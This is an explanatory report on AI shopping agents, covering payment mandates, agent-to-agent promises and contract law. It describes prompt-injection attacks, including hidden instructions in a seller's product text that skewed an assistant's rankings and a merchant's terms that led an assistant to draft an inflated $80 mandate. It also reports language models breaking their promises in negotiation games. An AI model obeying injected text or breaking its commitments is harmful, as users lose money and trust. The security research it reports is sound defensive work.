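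A user who does want repeat purchases can set a frequency, a maximum number and a total budget. Whoever checks those limits has to keep a running total of the assistant's spending.

### The names in version 0.1

Many pages still describe the first version of AP2, which used an Intent Mandate to record what the user wanted, a Cart Mandate to record the final purchase, and a Payment Mandate to authorize the transfer. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes an unattended purchase of concert tickets, in which the user would set detailed rules in an intent mandate and the agent would generate a cart mandate when the tickets go on sale.

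In version 0.2, a closed Checkout Mandate does roughly what the Cart Mandate did, and the open mandates do what the Intent Mandate did. The old names persist in recent research, such as *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, November 2026). Version 0.2 also added defenses against *replay*, in which someone presents a used mandate again.

### Tokens, card networks and stablecoins

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, uses a limited payment token instead of a mandate. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, list the token's limits as the amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. For the hotel booking, the assistant could receive a token worth $555 that works only at this hotel, for this session, until that evening, so a thief could not spend it elsewhere. On card systems, the issuer of such a token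 checks its limits before any money moves, as You and colleagues point out.

Under ACP, the merchant keeps the official record of what is in the checkout session, so a token that identifies the session would not reveal that the hotel had swapped the room for a worse one at the same price. AP2's hash would reveal the swap because the hash would change. But ACP is simpler and uses payment systems that merchants already have. If the user is present and trusts the shop, a token with a tight limit removes most of the risk of overspending.

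The card networks' schemes do not clearly compete with AP2. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals with identity. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer in purpose to AP2, but Mastercard developed it with Google and contributed it to FIDO as well, according to Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *agent payments protocol*. Verifiable Intent and AP2 may well become parts of one standard.

A mandate limits spending only if someone in the payment chain reads it. PayPal describes how its systems could carry mandates inside payment messages, but this is only a plan for adoption. The problem is more basic for payments in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that track an ordinary currency such as the dollar. No bank stands between the payer and the recipient, and the program that moves the coins checks only the fields that the user's wallet signed.

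With the usual x402 payment, those fields fix the recipient, the amount and the time limit, but not which order is being paid for or who may submit the payment. A thief who copied the signed payment could not redirect the money. But two orders at the same price can look identical, so a merchant could credit the payment to the wrong one. In a study of 26,653 stablecoin payments on Base, a network run by Coinbase, You and colleagues found that anyone holding the signature could have submitted 98.7% of them. To prevent mixed-up orders, they propose putting a hash of the mandate's terms in a field that the wallet already signs.

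### What a valid mandate leaves unproved

If every check succeeds, the hotel and the payment companies have good evidence that someone approved certain limits and that the purchase met them. They do not know whether the limits matched what the user wanted. She may have approved $600 because the assistant suggested it, or left out the quiet room because the form had no place for it.

The mandate also doesn't show that the assistant chose well. It would be equally valid if the assistant paid the full $600, got the hotel down to $495, or was manipulated by the hotel's agent. The AP2 documentation more or less acknowledges this when it says that limits bound the harm if an assistant chooses badly. The protection therefore depends on the limits, and a user who sets a high ceiling to give her assistant room to bargain also gives a manipulator more room.

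*From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026), a paper on fashion shopping, observes that AP2 and ACP do not cover whether what arrives matches the product ordered, or what a person needs to see before approving a purchase. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what each side agreed to, but other rules determine who bears the loss.

### Security tests of AP2

Researchers have tested these weaknesses mostly on systems they built themselves. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested version 0.1 with the user present. They built a shopping assistant on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2025, and had it look for outdoor basketball shoes. They ran ten trials with ordinary product descriptions and ten with hidden instructions in one seller's description. That seller's product came first in all ten manipulated trials and clearly conflicted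 with the shopper's request in six of them. In the ordinary trials, the assistant never put an irrelevant product first.

In ten further trials, a malicious user tried to talk the system into revealing another customer's data and succeeded twice. None of these attacks required breaking a signature.

The ranking result comes from only ten trials with one model and one shopping task, and newer models may be more resistant. The trials also measured which product the assistant ranked first, not what people bought. A user who is present can still reject a bad suggestion, although she can't compare it with products the assistant never showed her.

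Replay is easier to stop. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) simulated attacks that reused mandates or redirected them to another merchant. A basic checker that looked only at the signature and expiry time stopped none of the attacks, which was almost inevitable because it didn't look for reuse. Adding a rule that each mandate works only once, and a check that it belongs to the right merchant and task, stopped every attack. The more useful finding is that each check took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, so speed is a poor reason to leave these checks out. The study appeared in February 2026, before version 0.2 tightened the rules on reuse.

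Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own in five arrangements, ranging from one assistant facing one merchant agent to a marketplace with many sellers. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high severity in at least one arrangement. Eight outside raters then scored a sample of the threats and agreed with the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This suggests the scoring method is consistent, but it does not show how often the attacks would succeed in real shops.

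One of their five demonstrations is especially relevant to bargaining. A user asks for a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and a faulty update has made the assistant's consent checker accept such explanations too easily. The assistant drafts an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who receives the money. The Trusted Surface displays both the ceiling and the lack of a recipient restriction, describing them as room for checkout costs, and the user approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera.

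Every signature in that purchase is valid, and the user saw the $80 figure before approving it. Showing the user the correct figure therefore isn't enough if the assistant explains it misleadingly. Aviv and colleagues recommend that merchants' text never justify raising a limit, and that the Trusted Surface reject any ceiling above the user's own. That check would have stopped this attack, but only if the Trusted Surface had a record of the user's limit that the assistant could not change.

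In another demonstration, the payment side relied on fraud information that the assistant itself had written, and skipped a check meant to catch stolen cards. This problem has a simpler fix, which is to accept such information only if an authorized source has signed it.

Jiang and colleagues looked for gaps in the rules themselves using Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated rule. They checked 86 cases across AP2, ACP, x402 and a fourth payment protocol, and found 40 previously undocumented problems, including ten in AP2 and five in ACP.

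Some of AP2's problems are mundane. When merchants' ID fields were blank, AP2's Python software compared their names and websites instead, so it could accept a different merchant with the same details. A developer could also leave out the check that ties a payment to the final checkout, because the software did not require it. In ACP, one way of completing a purchase did not require the identifier that prevents a repeated request from creating a second order. At least in the model, an assistant that lost its connection and tried again could pay twice.

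Jiang and colleagues caution that the 40 problems have not been demonstrated in live services, which may have extra safeguards. Most of them also look fixable, since the researchers could add a missing check to each model and confirm that the problem went away. The camera purchase has no comparable fix, as the failure came from what the assistant believed and what the user accepted.

### When one assistant hires another

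A general assistant may pass the hotel booking to a specialist AI travel agent. According to AP2, its mandates could in principle support this, but version 0.2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope.

The user's open mandate contains her assistant's public key, so the travel agent cannot sign the closed mandate. The assistant could lend out its secret key, but then nobody could tell which of them had made the booking, and the travel agent could use the key for other tasks. The assistant could instead let the travel agent negotiate, then sign the final purchase itself. That keeps the authority in one place, but the assistant has to judge a deal that it didn't negotiate. Or it could ask the user to sign a new mandate for the travel agent, which defeats the purpose of the open mandate if she is on a flight.

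A standard for delegation would also have to keep agents from together spending more than the user authorized. Suppose the user sets a total of $600 for a trip, and her assistant authorizes one agent to spend $600 on a hotel and a second agent to spend $600 on a train. Each agent could obey its own limit while the two together spent $1,200. The assistant would need a way to give each agent only a share of the $600, and the payment companies would need to trace every share back to the user's total. The user would also need a way to cancel all the shares at once.

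Aviv and colleagues' analysis suggests that extra agents make existing problems worse. They rated reusing a mandate at 6.3 out of 10 when one agent did it and 6.7 when several agents could do it at once. They also describe chains of agents in which each step is valid on its own but the final purchase exceeds what the user intended.

A similar problem exists on the seller's side. If the assistant books through a travel marketplace, the mandate may name only the marketplace, even though a hotel sets the price and provides the room. The user has then authorized a payment to a company she recognizes, but the signed record may not show which hotel was responsible if something goes wrong with her stay.

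## Making a promise between agents credible

At 2 p.m., the hotel's merchant agent writes that it will hold a room until 6 p.m. at $185 a night, or $555 for three nights. The guest wants to look at the room options before she pays, but she can't until her flight lands at 5 p.m. She has already approved a rival hotel at $580, so her assistant can either rely on the hold or book the rival now.

The hotel's agent could have told her something weaker than a promise. "The room is $185 a night" is an *offer*, which the hotel can normally withdraw until somebody accepts it. "The room should still be free at six" is a prediction, and if it is wrong, the hotel has misjudged demand but broken no promise. "We plan to keep it for you" states an intention, which the hotel can honestly change at three o'clock. By promising to hold the room, the hotel gives up the freedom to change its mind. For the promise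 to be a commitment, the hotel must also back it with a penalty or remedy, such as $50 or an equivalent room nearby.

### Contract Net and public commitments

Programs were assigning each other work long before language models. In *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), Reid Smith described how a group of computers could divide up a problem, such as tracking vehicles with a network of sensors. A computer that has a task to assign, called the manager, announces the task, who is eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Other computers send bids. The manager awards the task to one bidder, called the contractor, which does the work and reports back. An assistant could find a hotel in much the same way, by announcing the dates and asking for rates by noon.

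Smith's computers all worked toward the same goal, so a contractor had no reason to drop a task for a better-paid one, but a hotel has a reason to cancel a booking if another guest will pay more for the room.

In the 1990s, researchers wrote general languages for messages between agents and defined each type of message by what the sender believed and wanted. One of these languages, FIPA-ACL, had 22 types. Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody outside an agent can check its beliefs. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, a proposal for communication between people's agents, considers this the fatal flaw of those languages, since nobody could test whether an agent complied with them. The objection also applies to the hotel. If "we will hold the room" only reports what the hotel's agent intends, the agent can sell the room at three and still claim that at two it intended to hold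 it.

Singh wanted to define messages by the public commitments they create. On this view, when a hotel's agent offers a guest a room, the hotel has an obligation to the guest whatever the agent privately intended, and anyone with the messages and the booking records can check whether the hotel met it. Researchers who built on this idea write the promise as C(hotel, guest, she accepts by 6 p.m., room at $185 a night), which lists who owes, who is owed, the condition and what is due. A commitment in this form records the hotel's obligation but doesn't by itself penalize the hotel for breaking it.

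The hotel creates the commitment when it sends the promise. If the guest accepts at five, the condition is met and the hotel owes her the room. It discharges the commitment by providing the stay at $185 a night. If she hasn't accepted by six, the commitment lapses and nobody has done anything wrong.

Suppose the hotel withdraws at four. If the terms let it withdraw for a $30 fee, paying the fee cancels the commitment. Without such a term, withdrawing violates the commitment, as would selling the room to someone else or raising the price. The guest can also release the hotel from the commitment at any time, for example if her trip is called off.

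Promise theory, a related school, holds that an agent can promise only its own behavior, as Liu notes. The hotel can promise a room at the back, but not quiet neighbors.

### What the standards can express

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines messages, tasks and the outputs of tasks. A message can contain text, files or structured data, so the hotel's agent can use one to send its promise with a price and a deadline. But these core objects give the assistant no standard way to recognize a binding offer. Developers could define a way to do this in an extension, which both sides would have to support.

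A2A's task states describe an agent's work on a request, although they look a little like the stages of a commitment because a task can end as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. If the assistant asks the hotel's agent to hold a room and the task is marked "completed", the agent has finished handling the request. The task would still be complete even if the hotel sold the room a minute later.

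UCP, the shopping protocol from Google and its partners, is more structured. Its *Checkout Capability* lets an assistant create, read, update, complete or cancel a checkout session, but has no operation for a counteroffer. The assistant can change what it wants to buy, and the business returns the price. The business must also run the session with deterministic code, so any negotiation between two language models has to finish before the price enters the checkout.

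Under UCP, a checkout session expires six hours after creation unless the business sets another time. A session opened at noon would therefore expire at 6 p.m. by default, but this does not guarantee the hotel's hold. UCP requires only the assistant's side to honor the expiry time. The business does not have to keep the price until then, and the session can be canceled at any point before completion.

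*Google Plans To Adopt UCP Draft Spec For AI Mode Hotel Booking* (Southern, 2026) reported in September that the UCP project had published a draft for hotel booking. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the draft lists availability checks, a preview and a completed booking among its functions, but does not mention a hold. Google checks the price and availability again just before it enables the "Book" button, a check that would matter less if the hotel had already guaranteed both.

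Some developers want a separate hold. One, hari-lgtm, argued in UCP's online forum that a shop can wait until checkout to count its stock, but a hotel has only one of a given room on a given night. If two agents ask for it at once, one has to be refused and should find out immediately. hari-lgtm proposed a timed lease on the room that begins before negotiation. Another developer replied that most services don't need this, since two customers rarely want the same haircut appointment and the shop can check at the end. A third built a working prototype that gives each hold its own ID and can require a deposit.

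The idea is not new to hotels. The *Booking Reservation Response Message Format* from RateGain, a travel-software company, has a field for how long a hotel will hold a reservation that the guest has not guaranteed. However, the field does not apply to the only booking method RateGain's interface supports.

| Standard | Binding offer | Deadline | Counteroffer | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
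| A2A | Only as message content | Only as message content | Only as message content | Only as message content |
| UCP checkout | A priced checkout, signed if AP2 is in use | Session expiry, six hours by default | No operation for it | None |
| AP2 | The merchant's signed checkout | Expiry of the user's mandates | None | None |

### What a signed checkout and a receipt commit the hotel to

When UCP and AP2 run together, the hotel has to sign every version of the checkout it sends. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the signature covers the whole checkout apart from AP2's own fields, so it covers the items, the total, the expiry time and any refund policy written there. Neither side can switch back to an unsigned checkout partway through. AP2 is designed to make a merchant's offer *non-repudiable*, meaning the merchant cannot plausibly deny having made it.

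The hotel's signature counts as a promise to honor the booking, but the hotel can still break it. If it raises the price to $595 after signing, the guest's mandate for $555 no longer matches the checkout and fails the hotel's check. The guest is left without a room, though she can prove that the hotel offered her one for $555.

Her position improves once the hotel accepts and returns a Checkout Receipt. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* specifies that this receipt contains the result, the time, a hash of the mandate and an order number. The receipt confirms a particular booking on terms the hotel signed. Neither this receipt nor the payment processor's shows that she got the room, because both are issued at the time of purchase.

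If a traveler whose assistant booked a room arrives to find the hotel full, she needs the checkout record as evidence. AP2 names only the assistant and the merchant as possible sources of that record, so if the assistant's maker has deleted its copy, she depends on the hotel to provide evidence against itself.

Many of the terms a buyer cares about are still written in ordinary language. AP2's sample checkout, for a $199 pair of sneakers, gives the return policy as "30-day returns", without specifying whether the buyer can return a pair she has worn. UCP has an optional field for such policies, but a business can leave it empty and link to its terms instead. The signature covers the link but not the page behind it, which the business could edit later. Anything the two agents agreed in conversation, such as a quiet room or a hold until six, is outside the signed checkout unless somebody writes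 it in.

### Why an unsecured promise is weak

Suppose the assistant relies on the hold and the rival hotel fills up during the afternoon. When the guest lands, the hotel's agent asks for $595, and she pays because that is still under her $600 limit. The table gives each side's gain over its reservation price, which is $600 for the guest and $495 for the hotel. If she books the rival, the hotel's room stays empty.

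| Assistant's choice at 2 p.m. | Hotel keeps the price at $555 | Hotel asks for $595 |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the hold | Guest $45, hotel $60 | Guest $5, hotel $100 |
| Book the rival at $580 | Guest $20, hotel $0 | Guest $20, hotel $0 |

A hotel that cares only about this booking makes $40 more by breaking its promise. An assistant that works this out books the rival. Compared with a kept promise, that leaves the guest $25 worse off and the hotel $60 worse off. Even an honest hotel loses the sale, because a dishonest one would have sent the same message. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*: one side has to give something up early, in this case the rival room, and the other can then take advantage.

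A deposit can make it more profitable for the hotel to keep its promise. Suppose the hotel leaves $50 with a payment company, which gives the money to the guest if the hotel breaks the hold. Asking for $595 would then bring the hotel only $50, compared with $60 for keeping its word. Any deposit above $40 would be enough. But deposits tie up money, and a hotel holding 200 rooms this way would need $10,000.

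*Escrow* deals with a different risk, that the guest pays in advance and gets nothing. A third party takes her $555 and releases it to the hotel when she checks in. A swindler with a fake hotel would earn nothing from her booking. But an honest hotel has to wait for its money, and escrow alone would not protect the afternoon hold, since the guest has not paid anything yet.

Repeated dealing can make a promise credible without a third party. Suppose the assistant never returns to a hotel that has broken a promise, and each kept promise earns the hotel $60. If the chance of another booking after each one is p, a hotel that always keeps its promises earns an average of 60/(1 − p) dollars in total, ignoring interest. Breaking a promise earns it $100 once, so the hotel does better by keeping its promises if p is above 40%. A business traveler who comes every month may well meet that condition,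 but a tourist probably won't. A popular assistant could help the tourist more by remembering how the hotel had treated its other users, which is the idea behind reputation scores.

A *self-executing contract* is a program that carries out the terms itself. The hotel's booking system could lock the room and the price until six, in a way its agent can't undo, or a payment program could refund the guest automatically if she cancels in time. The hotel then can't break those terms. This works for money and database entries, but not for terms a program can't carry out, such as a promise that the room will be quiet.

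### CT-Bench

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could solve this problem by writing contracts with each other. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a game for two players on a board of 16 squares. Both players start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Each step uses up a chip of the square's color. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green ones. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus five for every chip left, and one who doesn't gets nothing.

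In the main version, players cannot swap chips immediately. They can only promise to spend chips on each other's later steps, and they can break those promises. Wyse and colleagues used 20 boards on which each player could finish alone, 20 on which each needed the other's help, and 40 *asymmetric* boards on which only one player needed help. They told the models to be selfish. The six models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout and two sizes of Qwen-3, all from 2025, and each mostly played against a copy of itself.

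Without contracts, players failed to keep 32% of their promises on average, including cases where they had run out of the right chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku to 94% for the smaller Qwen.

The researchers then let the players negotiate one of three contracts before the first move. In a *code contract*, the players agreed who would pay for which squares, and a program made the payments. A player who could not pay scored zero. With an *ordinary-language contract*, another model read the negotiation at every move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. A *points contract* did not enforce the promises, but it transferred up to 20 points when a player reached the goal, which gave the other player a reason to help.

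| Contract | Games in which both players finished | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Asymmetric games in which both did better than alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% | 0% |
| Code | 79% | 89% | 6% |
| Ordinary language | 57% | 75% | 9% |
| Points | 62% | 78% | 10% |

Code contracts clearly helped, but ordinary-language contracts did not. On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79% of games with a code contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with an ordinary-language one. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four between them. Players with code contracts made up more of the shortfall through further deals. Those with ordinary-language contracts proposed half as many, often reasoning that the contract already gave them what they needed. Their failure to notice what the contract left out was a bigger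 problem than enforcement.

On all 40 asymmetric boards, models without a contract failed to find a deal that left both players better off than they would have been alone. Code contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68%, but the stronger player did not gain significantly. In about half of these contracts, each side paid for the same number of squares, although only one side needed the deal. The stronger player's agent was giving away its help despite instructions to be selfish, and a business would not keep using an agent that bargained this way.

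Delayed promises seem to be part of the reason. In another version of the game, the players could swap chips immediately, and both came out ahead on 20% of asymmetric boards without any contract.

Pairing different models showed the harm an unreliable partner can do. When GPT-4.1 played the smaller Qwen on boards where each needed the other, and Qwen moved first, Qwen kept six of its 102 promises and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. Both did better under a code contract, with Qwen averaging 65.2 points and GPT-4.1 averaging 48.5. The hotel and the guest would likewise both do better with a hold that neither could doubt.

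GPT-4.1 also bargained harder when it could see the other side's position. On asymmetric boards with points contracts, the stronger player negotiated a net 12.9 points when each side could see the other's chips and best route, and 5.1 when neither could. If a guest's assistant reveals that she has no other hotel to turn to, she can expect the hotel's assistant to bargain harder too.

These experiments were fairly small and used models well behind the current ones. Most models played each board once under each contract, and no pair met again, so the results do not show whether dealing with the same partner repeatedly would have made the models more honest. The comparison between contracts is more useful than the promise-breaking rates, which varied greatly from model to model.

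### Who decides whether the hotel kept its word

A judge has to decide whether the hotel loses its deposit. A skeptic could say that the guest has only swapped trust in the hotel for trust in the judge, who may be careless, biased or easy to fool.

A judge is necessary, but it does not have to be perfect. Suppose the judge takes the deposit from 90% of hotels that break a hold and, by mistake, from 5% of those that keep one. Breaking a hold then raises the hotel's chance of losing its deposit by 85 percentage points. To outweigh the $40 the hotel gains by breaking the hold, the deposit has to be more than $40/0.85, or about $47. At $48, an honest hotel loses an average of $2.40 per booking to mistakes. But if the judge is equally likely to punish honest and dishonest hotels, no deposit is large enough to deter a hotel from breaking a hold.

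The judge can verify some promises more reliably than others. A payment company can easily check whether the hotel charged $555. It is harder to check whether the room was available at four o'clock, because the hotel keeps the booking records. If the hotel promised a "quiet room", the judge would have only the guest's and the hotel's accounts to go on.

In CT-Bench, the model that enforced the ordinary-language contracts made three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, each time confusing a square in the contract with one nearby. That is impressive, but the figure doesn't include moves it wrongly refused. Squares on a board are also much easier to judge than noise, and the players weren't trying to deceive the model. A hotel with $50 at stake might try to deceive an AI judge, for instance by hiding instructions to it in booking records.

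The agents can make the judge's job easier by promising something simple to check. The hotel could promise a room on the fourth floor or higher, facing the courtyard, instead of a quiet room. The room number would settle most disputes, though the guest would have no claim if the courtyard turned out to be noisy. Wyse and colleagues expect precise contracts to do less well when the parties cannot foresee everything that might happen. The guest may have to rely on the hotel's goodwill or go to court over anything the terms leave out.

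## When an agreement made by software is legally binding

The guest can take the hotel to court only if she has a contract with it. The hotel's merchant agent quoted $555 without asking the manager, and her assistant accepted while she was on a plane, so no human on either side saw the deal before it was made. In most countries with laws on electronic trade, the deal still binds the guest and the hotel roughly as if they had typed the messages themselves.

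### Why the user is bound

The usual argument is that when an assistant accepts a hotel's offer, the guest has accepted it, because whatever a program does counts as the act of the person who uses it for that purpose. The assistant can't be the hotel's customer, since software is not a legal person and can't own money or owe a debt. The guest doesn't need to have the particular deal in mind, because contract law judges agreement mainly by outward conduct. The owner of a vending machine, for example, sells each can without knowing about the sale.

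The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model text from 1999. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Section 14 covers automated transactions. Under the Massachusetts version, published as the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", and an electronic agent and a person may also form one. The Colorado version, which Public.Law reproduces in *C.R.S. Section 24-71.3-114*, adds that ordinary law determines the terms.

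The word "may" is important because, if the hotel's agent writes "we could probably do $185", a court still has to decide whether that was an offer or a casual remark, just as it would if a clerk had written it.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also applies in New York. It prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents helped to make it. TinyFish points out that this protection applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind. Some other rule therefore has to attribute the assistant's action to the guest.

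UETA's drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool, whose user is normally responsible for the results. They had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, such as an automaker's computer ordering parts from a supplier's computer. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that UETA's definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to cover today's shopping agents, so they can probably bind their users.

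The guest would have more protection with a human travel agent. If she told him to spend at most $600 and he agreed to $900, the hotel could generally hold her to the deal only if she had given it reason to believe he was allowed to spend that much. On the tool view, the assistant has no legal authority that could be limited, so she bears the risk that it ignores her instructions. That seems fair for a vending machine but less so for software that can misread an instruction. A mandate could help by showing the hotel her limit, but AP2 lets the assistant withhold it. The hotel might therefore have no reason to doubt an acceptance at $900, even though the payment checks should stop the charge.

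### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations' trade-law commission adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 for countries to copy into their own statutes. Article 5 protects contracts that no person reviewed, much like UETA's section 14. Article 7 adds rules for attributing a system's actions to a person. If the two sides have agreed on a procedure for this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

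That person is not always easy to identify. UNCITRAL's guide to the model law (2025) lists several factors, including who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the action. Meta chooses the model behind Muse and runs it on its own computers, but the guest set the task and gets the room, so a court would most likely attribute the booking to her.

Article 7 does not determine who ultimately pays. The guide acknowledges that people now use systems run by others, over which they have little control, and leaves any claim against the provider to other law. The guest could owe the hotel $555 and still have a claim against Meta.

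Few countries, if any, have adopted the model law. The status table from UNCITRAL (2026), dated September 1, has no column for it. In May, the Parliament of Mauritius passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which recognizes contracts between two automated systems. But its wording follows a 2005 UN convention, and it has no equivalent of article 7. The act needs a proclamation before it takes effect. The Commonwealth's 2025 model law on digital trade also covers automated contracting, so more statutes may follow.

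One rule in the Mauritian act would help two bargaining agents. It treats a proposal open to everyone as an invitation to make offers, unless the seller clearly intends to be bound. The hotel's public rate of $630 would usually be an invitation. A message quoting one assistant $185 a night could be an offer that the assistant can accept.

### A room for $18.50

Suppose the hotel's agent misplaces a decimal point and quotes $18.50 a night instead of $185. The assistant accepts at once, and the guest gets three nights for $55.50, which is $439.50 below the hotel's minimum. If other assistants found the same price and booked 200 rooms for three nights each, the hotel would receive $87,900 less than its minimum for those rooms.

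The quote is still the hotel's, because even an unexpected output is attributed to the software's user. If the hotel signed the checkout under AP2, it also can't plausibly deny sending it. To escape the contract, the hotel has to argue *unilateral mistake*, meaning that one side was wrong about something basic.

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law. To cancel under its rule, the hotel must show that the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the deal, made the deal materially worse for the hotel, and was not a risk the hotel had taken on. It must also show either that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable or that the guest's side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

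The hotel has a good case for not honoring the quote of $18.50 a night. The assistant had seen a list price of $630 for the stay and a rival's price of $580, so a total of $55.50 should have looked wrong. If the hotel's agent had quoted $149 a night by mistake, the hotel would probably have to honor it, because hotels sometimes discount that much.

Article 8 of the model law, which countries can leave out, uses a similar test. The guest could not rely on the $18.50 quote if the hotel could not reasonably have expected it and she knew, or should have known, that the hotel did not expect it. The first condition is hard to apply to language models because anybody who lets one quote prices should expect an occasional error, so a guest could argue that the hotel expected mistakes of this kind. UNCITRAL's guide suggests a narrower test of whether the hotel could have expected this particular action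 in the circumstances. That reading makes more sense, since otherwise the article would help least with the unpredictable systems for which UNCITRAL mainly wrote it.

### Section 10 and a chance to correct errors

UETA's own rule on errors, in section 10, gives the hotel little help. If both sides had agreed to a procedure for catching errors, such as confirming any rate below half the list price, and only the hotel had followed it, the hotel could avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. Without such a procedure, the general law of mistake applies.

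The section's other protection is for individuals. Suppose the guest deals with the hotel's agent herself and types 13 nights instead of 3. If the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can undo the booking. To do so, she must notify the hotel promptly, not have benefited from anything she received, and follow reasonable instructions for returning it. The Mauritian act has a similar rule for typing errors.

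Section 10 covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with *another person's* electronic agent. If the guest correctly asks for March and her own assistant books May, she has made no error, and the assistant that made one is not another person's. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore seems too generous when it reads the section as letting users escape purchases by their own AI agents if they got no chance to correct an error. It is correct that a company's terms of service cannot remove the right that section 10 gives.

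She could argue that the assistant belongs to its maker, but then it is hard to see why the hotel should lose a booking because of the assistant's mistake. Providers still have good reason to add confirmation screens, because users who see the dates before the purchase will catch some errors, whether or not section 10 covers them.

### Whose knowledge counts

The law of mistake often depends on what the other side knew. When the other side is a program, a court has to decide whose knowledge to examine. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

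Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set prices automatically. In April 2017, a fault cut the exchange off from outside market data. Its software wrongly flagged some customers who traded with borrowed funds as having too little collateral, and began closing their positions by buying ether at whatever price was available. B2C2's program was offering ether at 10 bitcoins each, the fallback price it used when it had data on too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the trades went through at roughly 250 times that rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

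Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake, since they would never have agreed to such a price. Under Singapore's common law, this mistake would void the contracts only if B2C2 had actually known of it. Because the program itself could not know anything, the court looked at the programmer who had written the fallback price. It asked whether, at any time between writing the program and the trades, he had known or believed that no one would accept that price except by mistake. He had chosen it to protect B2C2 when the market was thin, and had not foreseen the fault. The court upheld the contracts by four to one.

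The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test works for a deterministic program because its programmer has in effect made the decision in advance. If B2C2's programmer had written the rule to exploit faults at exchanges, the court could have treated his plan as B2C2's knowledge.

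Nobody writes a comparable rule for the guest's assistant. Its developers trained a general model and never thought about this hotel. The guest set a $600 ceiling and was on a plane when the quote arrived. Neither the developers nor the guest knew of the mistake, so a strict version of the *Quoine* test would let her keep the room for $55.50. But the assistant may have compared the quote with the list price and written in its working notes that the hotel had probably made an error. A person who accepted the quote despite thinking it was probably an error would likely lose the booking.

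A court could treat those notes as the guest's knowledge, but it would have to go beyond *Quoine* to do so. The notes are also imperfect evidence, because the text a model produces while reasoning does not always reflect what led to its answer. This approach would also give assistants' makers a reason not to keep notes. UNCITRAL's delegates discussed a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which she put it into operation, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

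Mance's approach seems to fit better. A court can ask whether a reasonable person who saw $18.50 next to a $630 list price would have suspected an error, without having to attribute a mental state to the assistant. The drawback is that hotels would have less reason to check their prices, since they could undo the worst mistakes afterward, though they would still have to honor the smaller ones.

### Statements by a company's chatbot

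Software can also cost its user money by getting a fact wrong. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, to a customer its chatbot had misinformed. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected the idea, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal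 saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another.

The tribunal based its award on negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on, so it did not need to find that the chatbot had changed the terms of the ticket. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply easily to a hotel whose agent wrongly told a guest that she could cancel for free.

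Courts have since ruled on false statements by general chatbots, with mixed results. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. The journalist who got the answer had seen warnings about errors and did not believe it. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its Grok chatbot from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group, and treated Grok's posts as xAI's own statements. Both cases concerned reputation, and a guest who asks a hotel's own agent about the hotel's terms has a much better reason to rely on the answer.

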